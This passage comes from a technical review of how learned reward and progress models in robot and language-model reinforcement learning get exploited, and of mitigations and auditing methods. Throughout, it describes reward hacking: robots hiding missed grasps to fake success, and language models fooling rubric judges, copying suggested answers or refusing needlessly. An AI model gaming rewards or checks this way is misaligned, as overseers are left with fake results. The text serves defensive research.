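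A team therefore needs a measurement from outside the ensemble, such as a force reading or a human audit, but that measurement will have its own errors. If its noise has variance 0.02 and the ensemble's mean error has variance 0.01, comparing the ensemble's mean with the measurement gives an apparent error variance of 0.03, and the extra 0.02 looks just like a shared error. Afrin and Shihab remove the extra variance with a second outside measurement. They calculate the ensemble's error against each measurement, multiply the two errors and average the products over many behaviours. The noise averages out and 0.01 remains, provided that the two measurements' errors are independent of each other and of the ensemble's. A force sensor and a person inspecting the finished tower come closer to meeting this condition than two related vision models do.

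Estimating the error takes much less data than guaranteeing a limit on it. On school mathematics problems with known answers, Afrin and Shihab estimated an error variance of around 0.02 from 80 pairs of answers, but their guarantee had to add a safety margin of 0.61. They calculate that a useful guarantee would need about 100,000 pairs.

### More views and more estimates from one network

An extra camera can add information that a second model given the same image cannot. Tan and colleagues had their progress model judge 180 recorded attempts. It was right on 92.8% of them with several camera views and 83.9% with one, a difference of 16 attempts. They attribute the gap largely to moments when the hand covers the block.

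The advantage depends on how the system combines the views. Suppose two cameras see only the back of the hand and the model scores them at 0.8, while a third shows the block still on the table and scores 0.2. The mean is 0.6, and a majority vote would wrongly count the grasp as a success. The minimum is right here, but it would be wrong if only the third camera showed a real grasp and the model scored the two blocked views low. In both cases, the right score comes from the camera that can see the contact. Tan and colleagues give all the views to one network, which could learn from its training data which camera to rely on. However, the policy could learn a pose that hides the block from every camera.

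Their progress score also averages three estimates. On three real tasks, robots succeeded 85.0% of the time with the average, compared with 70.0% with the incremental estimate alone (the previous progress plus the latest predicted change), 65.7% with the forward estimate (measured from the start of the task) and 62.5% with the backward estimate (measured from the goal).

Averaging helps partly by stopping drift. If every predicted change is 0.01 too high, the incremental estimate alone is 0.5 too high after 50 steps. In the average, only a third of the previous error carries over to the next step, so if the other two estimates are right, the error settles at 0.005.

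An optional check asks whether the forward estimate F and the backward estimate B agree. It computes their mean M, the relative gap D and a weight w:

M = (F + B)/2,  D = |B − F| / (M + ε),  w = exp(−αD²),

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero and α sets the strictness. The new progress is then

p_new = p_old + (w/2) × (M − p_old + Δ),

where Δ is the predicted change since the last step. Take α = 5, an old progress of 0.3 and Δ = 0.1. If both estimates are 0.6, w is 1 and progress rises to 0.5. If they are 0.8 and 0.4, their mean is the same but w is only 0.11, and progress rises to just 0.32.

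Tan and colleagues introduced the check because the two estimates tend to diverge in situations unlike the training data. But the estimates are not independent, because the same network produces both from the same current images, and only the reference image differs. If the hand hides a missed grasp and both estimates are 0.8, w is 1 and progress jumps from 0.3 to 0.6. The check can catch errors that depend on the reference image, but information missing from the current images affects both estimates.

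The formula has two other weaknesses as a safeguard. First, it divides the gap by M, so a given gap lowers the weight least near the end of the task. With α = 5, a gap of 0.2 gives a weight of 0.11 when the mean is 0.3 and 0.78 when the mean is 0.9. Tan and colleagues chose this because they consider precise guidance most important early on, but a false completion reward occurs near the end, when progress passes 0.95. Second, a low weight preserves the old progress value, so if the robot drops the block and the two estimates disagree, progress stays high.

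### Withholding reward from uncertain matches

*RARM* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds the reward itself around a confidence check. Its Reference-Anchored Reward Model compares short video clips. It was trained on ordinary videos of people, animals and vehicles to score a pair of clips high if they come from the same stretch of a video, and low if one comes from elsewhere or is played backwards. For a new task, it needs one successful demonstration. It cuts the demonstration into overlapping clips and assigns each a progress value equal to its position in the demonstration.

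As the robot practises, the model compares its latest clip with every clip of the demonstration and takes the best match. The robot earns a reward of 1 only if the match is strong enough and its progress value exceeds the highest so far. Otherwise it earns 0. The threshold for demonstration clip j is

δⱼ = mⱼ − 0.5,

where mⱼ is the highest score that clip j gets when the model compares the demonstration with itself. This adjusts for the fact that some movements attract higher scores than others. If a clip's best score within the demonstration is 2.0, the robot must reach 1.5.

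One test compared reward models on two recordings of cloth folding, one successful and one failed. Each recording received a reward of 1 whenever the model's progress estimate reached a new maximum. The failed attempt received half as much reward as the successful one with RARM, 0.88 times as much with Robometer and 0.84 times as much with Tan and colleagues' model. Without RARM's confidence threshold, the failed attempt received about 1.89 times as much. This is a single pair of recordings, but removing the threshold also lowered success in two simulated tasks. A very strict threshold lowered it too, because the robot then rarely received any progress reward.

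Each reward was used to adapt the same starting policy on a real two-armed robot. The table shows how many of 30 trials succeeded after 90 training episodes.

| Task | Starting policy | Success signal only | Robometer | RARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 10 | 23 | 20 | 29 |
| Pick up an eraser | 5 | 20 | 20 | 25 |
| Pass an object between arms | 2 | 14 | 5 | 23 |
| Fold a shirt | 2 | 7 | 9 | 25 |

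RARM compared each attempt with a demonstration of the task, which may explain part of its lead over Robometer. An operator recorded whether each attempt had succeeded, so the results do not show how well RARM can detect success. Its reward is also not potential-based. It gives 1 for any advance, regardless of size, so a robot that moves through the demonstration in twenty advances receives five times as much progress reward as one that does so in four.

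The confidence check measures how closely the robot's movement resembles the demonstration, not whether the camera can see the result. If the hand also hides the block in the demonstration, a missed grasp may match it almost perfectly and pass the threshold. Yang, Wang and colleagues tested occlusion by placing a black box over part of the picture in a successful attempt, and the progress estimate stayed close to its expected course. This shows that the method can handle a partly blocked view, but a blocked view of a failure is more dangerous because the estimate should then stop rising. The researchers acknowledge that contact and grip stability are hard to judge from colour images, and suggest adding depth or touch sensors.

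### Sensors that fail differently

Catching a false score may take little extra information. Lee and colleagues describe an attempt in which a robot had to put a toy monkey on a towel. In the last frame the robot was holding the toy above the towel, but Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave the attempt the full score of 5 out of 5. The gripper's position sensor would have shown that the fingers were still closed around something.

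The same sensor helps when the hand hides the grasp from the camera. If the block is 4 centimetres wide, the closing fingers should stop 4 centimetres apart, and if they close completely, they have missed it. This measurement can mislead if the robot grips the wrong block or the edge of a tray, but a camera can often see those mistakes. Force sensors in the arm could also detect the weight of a lifted block.

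Touch sensors give more detail about the contact. In *Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras*, Yang, Tangri and colleagues (2026) compared them with a camera on the robot's wrist by adding each to policies that already had two other cameras. They ran 60 trials per condition.

| Task | Neither | Wrist camera | Touch | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take a marker out of an opaque bag | 21.7% | 50.0% | 81.7% | 71.7% |
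| Insert a plug | 15.0% | 33.3% | 46.7% | 50.0% |
| Wipe a whiteboard | 21.7% | 46.7% | 71.7% | 65.0% |

Touch beat the wrist camera on all three tasks, though the difference on the plug was not statistically significant. In a simpler task, placing a rigid block in a box, adding touch to a policy that already had the wrist camera made no difference. The sensors fed the policy, not a reward, and the researchers trained each policy only once. Still, the results suggest that touch carries information about contact that a nearby camera misses.

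*TaRL* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) bases its reward on touch. It adapts ReWiND, a camera-based progress model, by replacing the video with maps of how the surfaces of two fingertip sensors deform. In one gear-assembly attempt, the camera-based score rose quickly and levelled off once the gripper reached the gear, while the touch-based score kept rising until the gear was in place. When objects were in new positions, the gap between the camera-based model's average scores for successes and failures fell from 0.5 to 0.1, even though it had trained on several positions. The touch-based model still separated successes from failures well after training on only one.

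Adding the touch reward raised the success rate for threading a nut from 34% to 56% in simulation, and for picking up a cube from 37% to 97% on a real robot. The real robot learned from a fixed set of recorded attempts, so it could not try out ways to fool the sensor. A robot that could practise might learn to squeeze something other than the cube. In simulation, using the camera and touch rewards together sped up learning further, and Wu and colleagues conclude that the two help in different phases of a task.

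Adding a less accurate sensor can reduce error more than adding a second camera if the sensor's errors are unrelated to the first camera's. Suppose a camera-based score has an error with a standard deviation of 0.10. Averaging it with an equally accurate second camera score, at an error correlation of 0.8, lowers the standard deviation to 0.095. Averaging it instead with a touch-based score, whose error has a standard deviation of 0.15 and is uncorrelated with the camera's, lowers it to 0.090.

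A success test is safer if the second sensor is a separate condition rather than another input to the same network. If the images alone predict the labels in the training data, the network may learn to ignore touch. With a separate condition, hiding the hand is not enough to earn the completion reward, because the fingers must also have stopped at the width of the block. Training will still favour any wrong behaviour that satisfies both conditions, so the team should look for one before training, for example by having the robot grip the wrong block behind its own hand.

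## Limiting how far the policy can exploit the learned reward

No test before training will find every error in a progress model, so a team also needs to limit how much the policy can gain from the errors that remain. Capping the total progress reward in an episode helps, and so does lowering the reward when several models disagree. During training, the team can also keep the policy close to known behaviour or remove the progress reward once the robot has started to succeed.

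### Staying close to a reference policy

The usual restraint for language models is a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, usually the starting one. Training then maximises

average score − β × (KL divergence from the reference policy).

Let π₀(y) be the probability of behaviour y under the reference policy, π(y) its probability under the trained policy, and r(y) its score. The KL divergence is the average of ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the trained policy's behaviour. Giving y slightly more probability changes the objective at the rate

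r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) − β.

At the optimum, moving probability from one behaviour to another cannot help, so this rate must be the same for every behaviour. Solving for π(y) gives the formula that Luo and colleagues used to predict the rise in false progress, in which π(y) is proportional to

π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β).

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the full derivation. Physicists know the result as the Boltzmann distribution (*Exponential families from a single KL identity*, 2026).

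Suppose the reference policy really succeeds in 5% of attempts, which score 1.0, and fakes success in 0.1%, which score 1.2. All other attempts score 0. After training, the number of fakes per real success is

(0.001/0.05) × e^(0.2/β).

This is about 0.15 at β = 0.1 and about 440 at β = 0.02.

| β | Real success | Fake success | Other failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 27.8% | 0.8% | 71.4% |
| 0.15 | 90.9% | 6.9% | 2.2% |
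| 0.1 | 87.1% | 12.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.05 | 47.8% | 52.2% | 0% |
| 0.02 | 0.2% | 99.8% | 0% |

As the penalty weight β falls from 0.5 to 0.02, the average learned score rises steadily from 0.29 to 1.20, while real success peaks at about 91% and then collapses. Moderate β works because fake successes start out 50 times rarer than real ones and score only slightly higher, not because the penalty identifies fakes. The right β also depends on the scale of the scores, since doubling every score has the same effect as halving β.

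With a strong penalty, the policy learns little. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) notes that as the penalty grows, the best policy approaches the reference policy, which can make the learning problem trivial.

*Advantage Matching* (2026) shows that the same formula applies to each action in tasks with many steps, with the score replaced by the expected future return after that action minus the expected future penalties. The penalty can discourage useful exploration. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) points out that it keeps the agent away from alternatives wherever the reference policy is nearly certain what to do. Suppose a reference policy trained on a few demonstrations approaches the block from the left in 999 of 1,000 attempts. Always approaching from the right then incurs a penalty of β × ln 1,000,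 or about 6.9β. At β = 0.2 the penalty is 1.4, which exceeds a task reward of 1, so the robot will probably keep approaching from the left even if that never works.

### Limiting which states the policy visits

A penalty on actions can also be too weak, because small changes in action can add up. Suppose the reference policy moves the arm one millimetre left or right at random in each of 400 steps. A policy that moves left 55% of the time has a KL divergence of only 0.005 per step, but it ends up 40 millimetres to the left on average. The reference policy gets that far left in only about one attempt in 40. At β = 0.1, the total penalty over the 400 steps is 0.2.

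*Correlated Proxies* gives an example from simulated diabetes care, where the learned reward puts too much weight on the price of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step looks similar in its actions, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan therefore penalise changes in how often the policy visits each combination of state and action. They measure the change with the χ² (chi-squared) divergence:

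χ² = average of (new frequency / reference frequency) − 1,

where the average is over the new policy's behaviour. If a policy spends all its time on behaviour that takes up a thousandth of the reference policy's time, its χ² divergence is 999, whereas its KL divergence is only 6.9.

This penalty comes with a guarantee. Let ρ be the correlation between the learned and true rewards on the reference policy's behaviour, and measure gains in average reward in standard deviations of each reward on that behaviour. Then

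true gain ≥ (1/ρ) × [learned gain − √((1 − ρ²)χ²)].

With ρ = 0.8, a learned gain of 1 and χ² = 1, the bound guarantees a true gain of at least 0.5. If χ² rises to 999, the learned gain must exceed 19 to guarantee any improvement. A team can estimate ρ by having people score a sample of the reference policy's attempts, so the team doesn't need new labels as the policy changes. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that almost none of the penalties based on actions alone can give such a guarantee.

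The drawback is that nobody can directly calculate how often a robot visits each state. Laidlaw and colleagues instead train an extra network to distinguish the two policies' behaviour, and use its output to compute a penalty. That network has to keep learning as the policy changes, and it can make errors of its own.

They compared the penalties in five settings. In the simplest, a robot waters tomatoes on a small grid, but the learned reward is also high when the robot stands in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes look watered. The table gives the true reward for the four settings with more than one step. Higher is better, and scores are comparable only within a column.

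| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Learned reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| χ² penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, optimising the learned reward made every policy much worse than the reference policy. The KL penalty prevented this, but in the pandemic and glucose settings performance stayed roughly where it had started. The χ² penalty on states and actions did better than the KL penalty in all four settings. However, the table shows each penalty at its best strength, which the researchers chose using the true reward. A robotics team without the true reward would have to choose the strength less reliably.

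A limit on visited states discourages unusual behaviour, whether or not that behaviour makes real progress. If the reference policy's hand hides the block in most real grasps, a missed grasp behind the hand will not look unusual to a network that sees only camera images.

### Staying within what the reward model has seen

The reference policy's behaviour may differ from the behaviour in the reward model's training data. A KL penalty can therefore discourage behaviour that the reward model scores accurately while allowing behaviour that is missing from its training data. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) bases the restraint on the training data instead. It gives a language reward model a second output that predicts the next word fragment in the answers the model was trained on. When the policy produces a fragment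 that this prediction rules out, the learner assigns that choice the lowest possible value and leaves the values of other choices unchanged.

Their measurements support the idea that unfamiliar answers are harder to score. They paired answers from training with answers from the initial policy and used a gold model to decide which was better. The reward model agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of pairs when the answers contained only familiar choices, and on 58.1% when they included an unfamiliar one. With the new method, true quality kept rising at KL divergences where the quality of policies trained with a KL penalty had already begun to decline.

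Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes the reward model is accurate on familiar behaviour. It therefore gives little protection when a grasp has missed but the view looks familiar and doesn't show the miss.

### Fading the progress reward out

If the task reward is trustworthy, a team can use the progress reward to get learning started and then remove it. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, call their version Policy-Invariant Explicit Shaping, or PIES. The learner keeps two estimates for each action: Q, the expected return from the task reward alone, and P, the expected return from the added reward alone. When it isn't exploring at random, it picks the action with the highest

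Q + ξP.

The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode, so after C episodes only the task reward influences the choice.

Suppose covering the block has P = 0.8 and Q = 0, while grasping it has P = 0.5 and Q = 0.2. The robot chooses covering at first, but switches to grasping once ξ falls below two thirds. Q contains no error from the progress reward because the learner never added that reward to Q. However, if the robot has never completed a grasp by the time ξ reaches 0, Q is 0 for both actions and the robot has no basis for choosing between them.

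Behboudian and colleagues developed PIES after finding a flaw in a 2015 method for turning any added reward into a potential during training. After the shaping terms cancel, −Φ(s, a) remains. Because this potential depends on the action as well as the state, the remaining term can differ between actions and change which one looks best. Adding the current potential back when choosing an action restores the policy-invariance guarantee.

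The researchers tested these methods on a two-by-two grid, with advice that rewarded moves away from the goal. The 2015 method never settled on the shortest route, even with more exploration, but the corrected version and PIES both did. With good advice, the corrected version learned more slowly than an agent without advice. PIES learned faster than the agent without advice, on this grid and in two harder tasks, a 20-by-20 grid and balancing a pole on a cart.

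Choosing the fading speed is harder than these tests make it look. On the small grid, the researchers used C = 5 for the bad advice and C = 50 for the good advice because those values worked best, but a team that doesn't know how good its progress model is can't choose that way.

Fading out the learned progress reward doesn't protect against a learned success test that accepts faked successes. It also can't be used for a robot like SOLE-R1's, whose only reward comes from a progress model, because there is no task reward to fade to.

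### Keeping a bonus without changing the best policy

Some tasks are so hard that the agent still needs the extra reward late in training. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in Montezuma's Revenge with a novelty bonus. They adapted PIES so that the bonus itself faded to zero halfway through training. The agent did well at first, but its score dropped quickly as the bonus neared zero and never recovered.

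Forbes and colleagues' 2024 method can instead cancel all the bonuses at the end of the episode, but discounting makes this fail in long episodes. With γ = 0.99, cancelling a bonus of 1 from the first step requires a penalty of about 23,000 on the thousandth step. In the test, agents trained this way never earned any points in the game.

Their newer method, ADOPS, adjusts a bonus only when it would change which actions look good. It uses separate estimates of future task reward and future bonuses. Suppose covering the block has a task value of 0.1 and a bonus value of 0.85, while the current policy averages 0.3 and 0.5. Covering the block is worse for the task, but its total of 0.95 exceeds the policy's average total of 0.80. ADOPS therefore reduces the bonus by slightly more than 0.15 to bring the total just below 0.80. If an action is at least as good as average for the task, ADOPS instead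 raises the bonus if needed to keep the total from falling below average.

Unlike potential-based shaping, ADOPS lets the total bonus depend on what the agent does. The proof that it preserves the optimal policies assumes accurate value estimates and a learner that doesn't settle on a policy that a small change would clearly improve. The estimates are least reliable early in training. Until the robot first succeeds, every action has an estimated task value of 0, so ADOPS has no basis for reducing any bonus.

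Forbes and colleagues ran each main version 20 times, and all the versions ended with higher scores than PIES. A version that introduced the corrections gradually also scored significantly higher than the unmodified bonus (p = 0.038). This evidence comes from one game with a novelty bonus, and a progress model's errors may be harder to correct. The method also uses the task reward to determine which actions are worse, so a false success would introduce errors there too.

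### Correcting the model while the policy learns

A team can also lower falsely high scores as they appear. Ayalew, Zhang and colleagues (2025) do this without new labels in *PROGRESSOR*. Their model learns progress from the order of frames in expert videos. While the robot practises, they repeatedly train the model to output 0.9 times its current score for frames from the robot's recent attempts. They call this *push-back*. They also keep training the model on the expert videos with the original labels, so that scores for expert behaviour stay high.

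If a view appears only in the robot's attempts and the model fully learns each new target, ten rounds of push-back reduce a score of 0.8 to 0.28. For a view that also appears in the expert videos, the two kinds of training pull in opposite directions. Suppose half of the training examples of that view come from each source and the expert label is p. With squared error, the score m settles where

m = 0.5p + 0.5 × 0.9m,

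which gives m = 0.91p. If nine tenths of the examples come from the robot, the score falls to 0.53p. As the robot gets better and produces more expert-like views, push-back therefore lowers the scores for its real successes as well.

This may have happened in the simplest of the six simulated tasks that Ayalew and colleagues tested, reaching for a target. The robot quickly learned to succeed, but its return then declined, and it declined more with push-back than without. They suspect that push-back had started to penalise nearly expert behaviour. On harder tasks, such as opening a door and using a hammer, push-back clearly helped. Push-back offers less protection against a missed grasp hidden behind the hand, because the expert videos keep the score for that view high.

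Correcting the reward model during training creates a *moving-target problem*, because each correction leaves the policy's value estimates out of date. Suppose the robot receives the model's score as its reward and hovers where the score is 0.9. With γ = 0.95, the value of hovering is 0.9/0.05 = 18. If a correction lowers the score to 0.1, the true value drops to 2, but a learner that moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards each new target needs about 460 updates to remove 90% of the difference. If the model changes again before then, the estimates may never become accurate. The policy may also find a new error after each correction, and a model trained only on the latest failures can forget the earlier ones.

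*FIERCE* (Tan, Tu and colleagues, 2026) alternates between updating the progress model and training the policy. In each round, the robot makes new attempts, and an independent check records which ones succeeded. The team updates the model with these successes and failures along with older data, then freezes it, recomputes the rewards of all stored steps and trains the policy. The reward model therefore stays fixed while the policy trains.

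They tested this with a real robot on inserting a peg and stacking cups, with 300 practice attempts per task. The final success rates were 91% and 93%, compared with 83% and 89% when they stopped updating the model after its initial adaptation to the task. Each figure comes from a single training run, so some of the difference may be due to chance. The reward also included a penalty for predicted failure, which they say can change the optimal policy. Without the penalty, the success rates were 82% and 88%.

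The labels must also contain information that the model lacks, which people's judgements of the simulated hand in 2017 did not.

### Calling for help instead of rewarding progress

Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2026), in *Reward-DAgger*, avoid the moving target by not using the progress score as a reward at all. They use Robometer to decide when a robot needs help. A person takes over if either of two things happens:

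- The score falls almost continuously over 75 steps and ends at least 0.05 below its highest point in that period, as it might after the robot drops an object.
- The score shows no upward trend over 225 steps, as it might when the robot repeatedly misses a grasp.

When a person is called, they finish the attempt, and the policy then learns to imitate these corrections along with the original demonstrations. The progress model and the rules for calling a person stay the same. An error in the score can cause a missed or unnecessary call, but training does not reward the policy for finding such errors.

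Li and colleagues compared their method on a real robot with two others that also request help. ThriftyDAgger requests it when a situation is unfamiliar or risky, and Diff-DAgger requests it when the policy is uncertain. The table shows how often each method succeeded without help over 20 trials, after two rounds of corrections.

| Task | Before corrections | Reward-DAgger | ThriftyDAgger | Diff-DAgger |
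|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack two blocks | 65% | 80% | 55% | 70% |
| Put a marker in a cup | 20% | 40% | 25% | 40% |
| Move bread to a bowl | 35% | 45% | 50% | 30% |
| Empty a basket | 75% | 90% | 80% | 80% |

Reward-DAgger improved all four policies, though with 20 trials many of the differences between methods could be due to chance. Li and colleagues chose its settings in simulation and didn't adjust them for the real robot.

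The method needs a person on call, and it responds only after something has gone wrong. It may take several seconds to detect that a robot is stuck, which could be too late if the failure is dangerous. It also calls nobody if the score is wrong but keeps rising, as can happen when the model scores a missed grasp as a success. The robot then learns nothing from the failure, but training doesn't reinforce it either.

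### Reducing updates that a small error could reverse

A reward error does most damage when it makes training reinforce behaviour it should discourage. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) estimates how easily this could happen for each answer from a language model. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt, and the reward model scores them. An answer's *advantage* A is its score minus the group's average. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

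In many reward models, the last layer computes the score as a weighted sum of features. Let d be the distance between an answer's features and the group's average features. The smallest change in the last layer's weights that could reverse the sign of A is

Δ = |A|/d.

SignCert-PO multiplies each update by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε is the size of error to guard against. Suppose two answers both score 0.3 above average, but their feature distances are 1 and 6. Dividing 0.3 by these distances gives Δ values of 0.3 and 0.05. With ε = 0.1, the first update keeps 67% of its size, while the second is multiplied by −1, so training makes the second answer less likely even though it scored above average. In practice, Ono and colleagues set ε to reverse the updates for a chosen share of the answers in each batch.

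The table compares SignCert-PO with other restraints. It shows the percentage of each method's answers that a separate model, used as the judge of true quality, preferred to a reference answer. "Standard" is ordinary training on the learned reward, "ensemble" subtracts a penalty for disagreement between three reward models, and "familiar behaviour" is Dai and colleagues' method.

| Task and policy | Before training | Standard | Ensemble | Familiar behaviour | SignCert-PO |
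|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 6.1 | 40.4 | 60.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 59.6 | 78.3 | 66.0 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 38.1 | 50.0 | 72.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 81.8 | 63.1 | 91.2 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 38.3 | 31.3 | 48.6 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 46.9 | 43.8 | 50.8 |

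SignCert-PO was the best of these methods in five of the six settings and added almost no computing time. Its advantage was largest where the reward model was small or had little training data. Dai and colleagues' method was best in the remaining setting, but did worse than standard training for the two larger summarisation policies. Several of the comparison figures come from single runs, and the researchers used the judge's verdicts to tune every method.

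Ono and colleagues tested only language models. A robotics team could try the same calculation on several attempts from the same starting position, but the method measures how sensitive an update is to the reward model's parameters, not whether the update is right. If the model gives a hidden, missed grasp a high score by a wide margin, Δ can be large and the update keeps most of its weight. The method also doesn't replace a KL penalty. With the smallest Pythia policy and a very weak penalty of β = 0.001, true quality collapsed under both SignCert-PO and standard training. At β = 0.005 and 0.01, SignCert-PO did better than standard training with the same penalty.

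## Auditing the trained policy before accepting it

A KL penalty or a fading reward limits how far a policy can exploit the progress model, but a team still has to check how much it exploited the model in practice. The team needs a measure of success based on evidence that the progress model never receives, such as the simulator's exact state, force-sensor readings or a person's inspection of the finished tower.

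### Comparing the learned reward with measured success

During training, the team saves copies of the policy, called *checkpoints*. It runs each one from the same starting positions and plots the average learned reward and the share of attempts that really succeeded. *Q-OIL* (2026), a study of robots that learn with human help, also tests checkpoints on a fixed set of starting conditions, which keeps one checkpoint from looking better merely because it drew easier positions.

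Testing every checkpoint on a real robot may take too long. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) starts with the earliest checkpoint and repeatedly picks the next one whose learned reward exceeds the last pick's by at least a fixed amount. It also includes the final checkpoint and the one with the highest reward. With a step of 0.1 and rewards of 0.20, 0.24, 0.31, 0.33 and 0.45, this selects the first, third and fifth checkpoints. Success can keep falling after the reward levels off, so a few checkpoints at regular intervals are worth testing too.

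**Both curves rise.** The policy is probably improving, but a particular misbehaviour may also be becoming more common, as opening the wrong drawer did in Luo and colleagues' experiments with Robometer. In one set of runs, of the attempts that had previously failed in other ways, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-drawer failures. The team should therefore count each kind of failure separately, along with side effects in successful attempts.

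Gentler training only slowed the growth of wrong-drawer failures, so the reward had to change. In the simulator, Luo and colleagues moved every object the instruction didn't name back to its original place, rendered the images again and scored the new images instead. On the real arm, policies trained with this reward opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for policies trained with ordinary Robometer, and succeeded about as often.

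They also turned their formula for the rise in false progress into a test to run before training starts or resumes. People or a simulator label a few hundred attempts by the current policy, and the team checks whether any bad behaviour scores higher on average than the attempts it could replace. The test's predictions were correct in all nine of their studies, and in seven they were made before training. Each test used 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 in a single training run.

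**If only the learned reward rises,** the policy is probably exploiting it. The team should stop training, return to the checkpoint with the best measured success and correct the reward before continuing. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained language models to answer medical and science questions. One model judged the answers against a list of criteria during training, and three stronger models formed a separate panel. Every 25 training iterations, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly accepted as met and measured the share that all three panel models rejected.

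That share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions with a weak training judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with a stronger one. The policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 on an outside medical benchmark and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The training reward was still at or near its highest value at the end, so monitoring it alone would have given no reason to stop training.

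The best checkpoint can be the starting policy. In *Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a small language model did arithmetic problems that came with a suggested answer. The learned reward rose to 0.959 while accuracy fell from a peak of 81.8% to 31.8%, because the model had learned to copy the suggestion almost every time. In two of three runs, no later checkpoint beat the untrained policy. Replacing a fifth of the learned rewards with verified ones still left accuracy at 44.8%. Occasional checks prevented the collapse only when the training method used them to correct the learned reward.

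**Neither curve rises.** The reward may give too little guidance, as it did in most of SOLE-R1's failed tasks, where perceived and true success were both low. To check, the team can use the reward to score some successful demonstrations and half-finished attempts. If these score no higher than failures, more training is unlikely to help. If the scores are correct, the robot probably isn't finding good behaviour, and demonstrations or more exploration may help.

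A policy that does well early in training can still get worse later. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) simulates training in which an imperfect checker accepts two thirds of the initial answers, and varies how many of the accepted answers are hacks. With few hacks, acceptance and correctness rose together throughout. With many, correctness fell from the beginning. With an intermediate number, it fell only later. The checker's records alone were not enough to distinguish these cases.

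Small changes may also be noise. If two checkpoints each succeed 70% of the time and the team runs 100 attempts on each, the difference between their measured success rates has a standard error of 6.5 percentage points. Picking the checkpoint with the best result also biases its measured success rate upward. If ten checkpoints all have a true success rate of 70% and each gets 20 attempts, the highest measured rate will average about 85%, so the team should test the chosen checkpoint again with new attempts.

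If nobody can measure true success at every checkpoint, a panel of other models is a cheaper substitute. Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Checker*, a survey of about 150 ways to check robot behaviour, propose the ratio

(gain in the panel's score) / (gain in the training model's score).

If the learned reward rises from 0.3 to 0.8 and the panel's score rises from 0.3 to 0.4, the panel's gain is a fifth of the learned reward's gain. This ratio is unstable when the learned reward's gain is small, so reporting both gains is recommended. A ratio near 1 is still weak evidence that the policy improved if the panel shares the learned reward's errors.

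### A measured case with image-reading models

In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared trained models with their starting points. They used four sizes of Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model, with 2 to 32 billion parameters. Each model first learned from example answers and then trained by reinforcement learning to decide whether to answer or refuse questions about images. A 235-billion-parameter model that was not used in this training judged the results.

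The researchers tested three rewards. The *outcome-only* reward depended mainly on whether the model refused. Refusing a risky question earned 3 points and answering it lost 3. Refusing a harmless question lost 1.5 points and answering it earned 1.5. The *answer-aware* reward gave less weight to refusing and added points for words that also appeared in a reference answer. The *evidence-aware* reward added points for naming things in the image and subtracted points for unsupported words, but it checked only keywords.

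They report four measures:

- The *reward hacking rate* is the share of the trained model's answers that the judge classed as hacking, for example a needless refusal.
- The *newly rewarded failure rate* is the same share, counted only where the trained model's answer earned a higher learned reward than the starting model's answer.
- The *reward-oracle gap* is the average change in the judge's quality score, on a scale from 0 to 10, between the starting model and the trained one.
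- The *worse rate* is the share of questions on which that score fell.

If 30 of 100 answers are hacks, the reward hacking rate is 30%. If 40 of the 100 earned a higher reward than before and 20 of those are hacks, the newly rewarded failure rate is 50%. The next table gives results on clearly harmless or clearly risky questions.

| Model size | Hacking rate, outcome-only | Hacking rate, answer-aware | Hacking rate, evidence-aware | Quality change, answer-aware | Worse rate, answer-aware |
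|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% | +0.21 | 40.0% |
| 4B | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% | +0.48 | 35.3% |
| 8B | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% | +0.01 | 41.7% |
| 32B | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% | +0.22 | 26.4% |

Larger models hacked less, but improving the reward often reduced hacking more than increasing model size. The 4B model with the answer-aware reward had a lower hacking rate than the 32B model with the outcome-only reward. With the outcome-only reward, average quality fell by 0.98 points for the smallest model and 0.64 points for the largest, whose answers got worse on 54.9% of questions. Adding borderline questions raised the smallest model's hacking rate to 48.1%.

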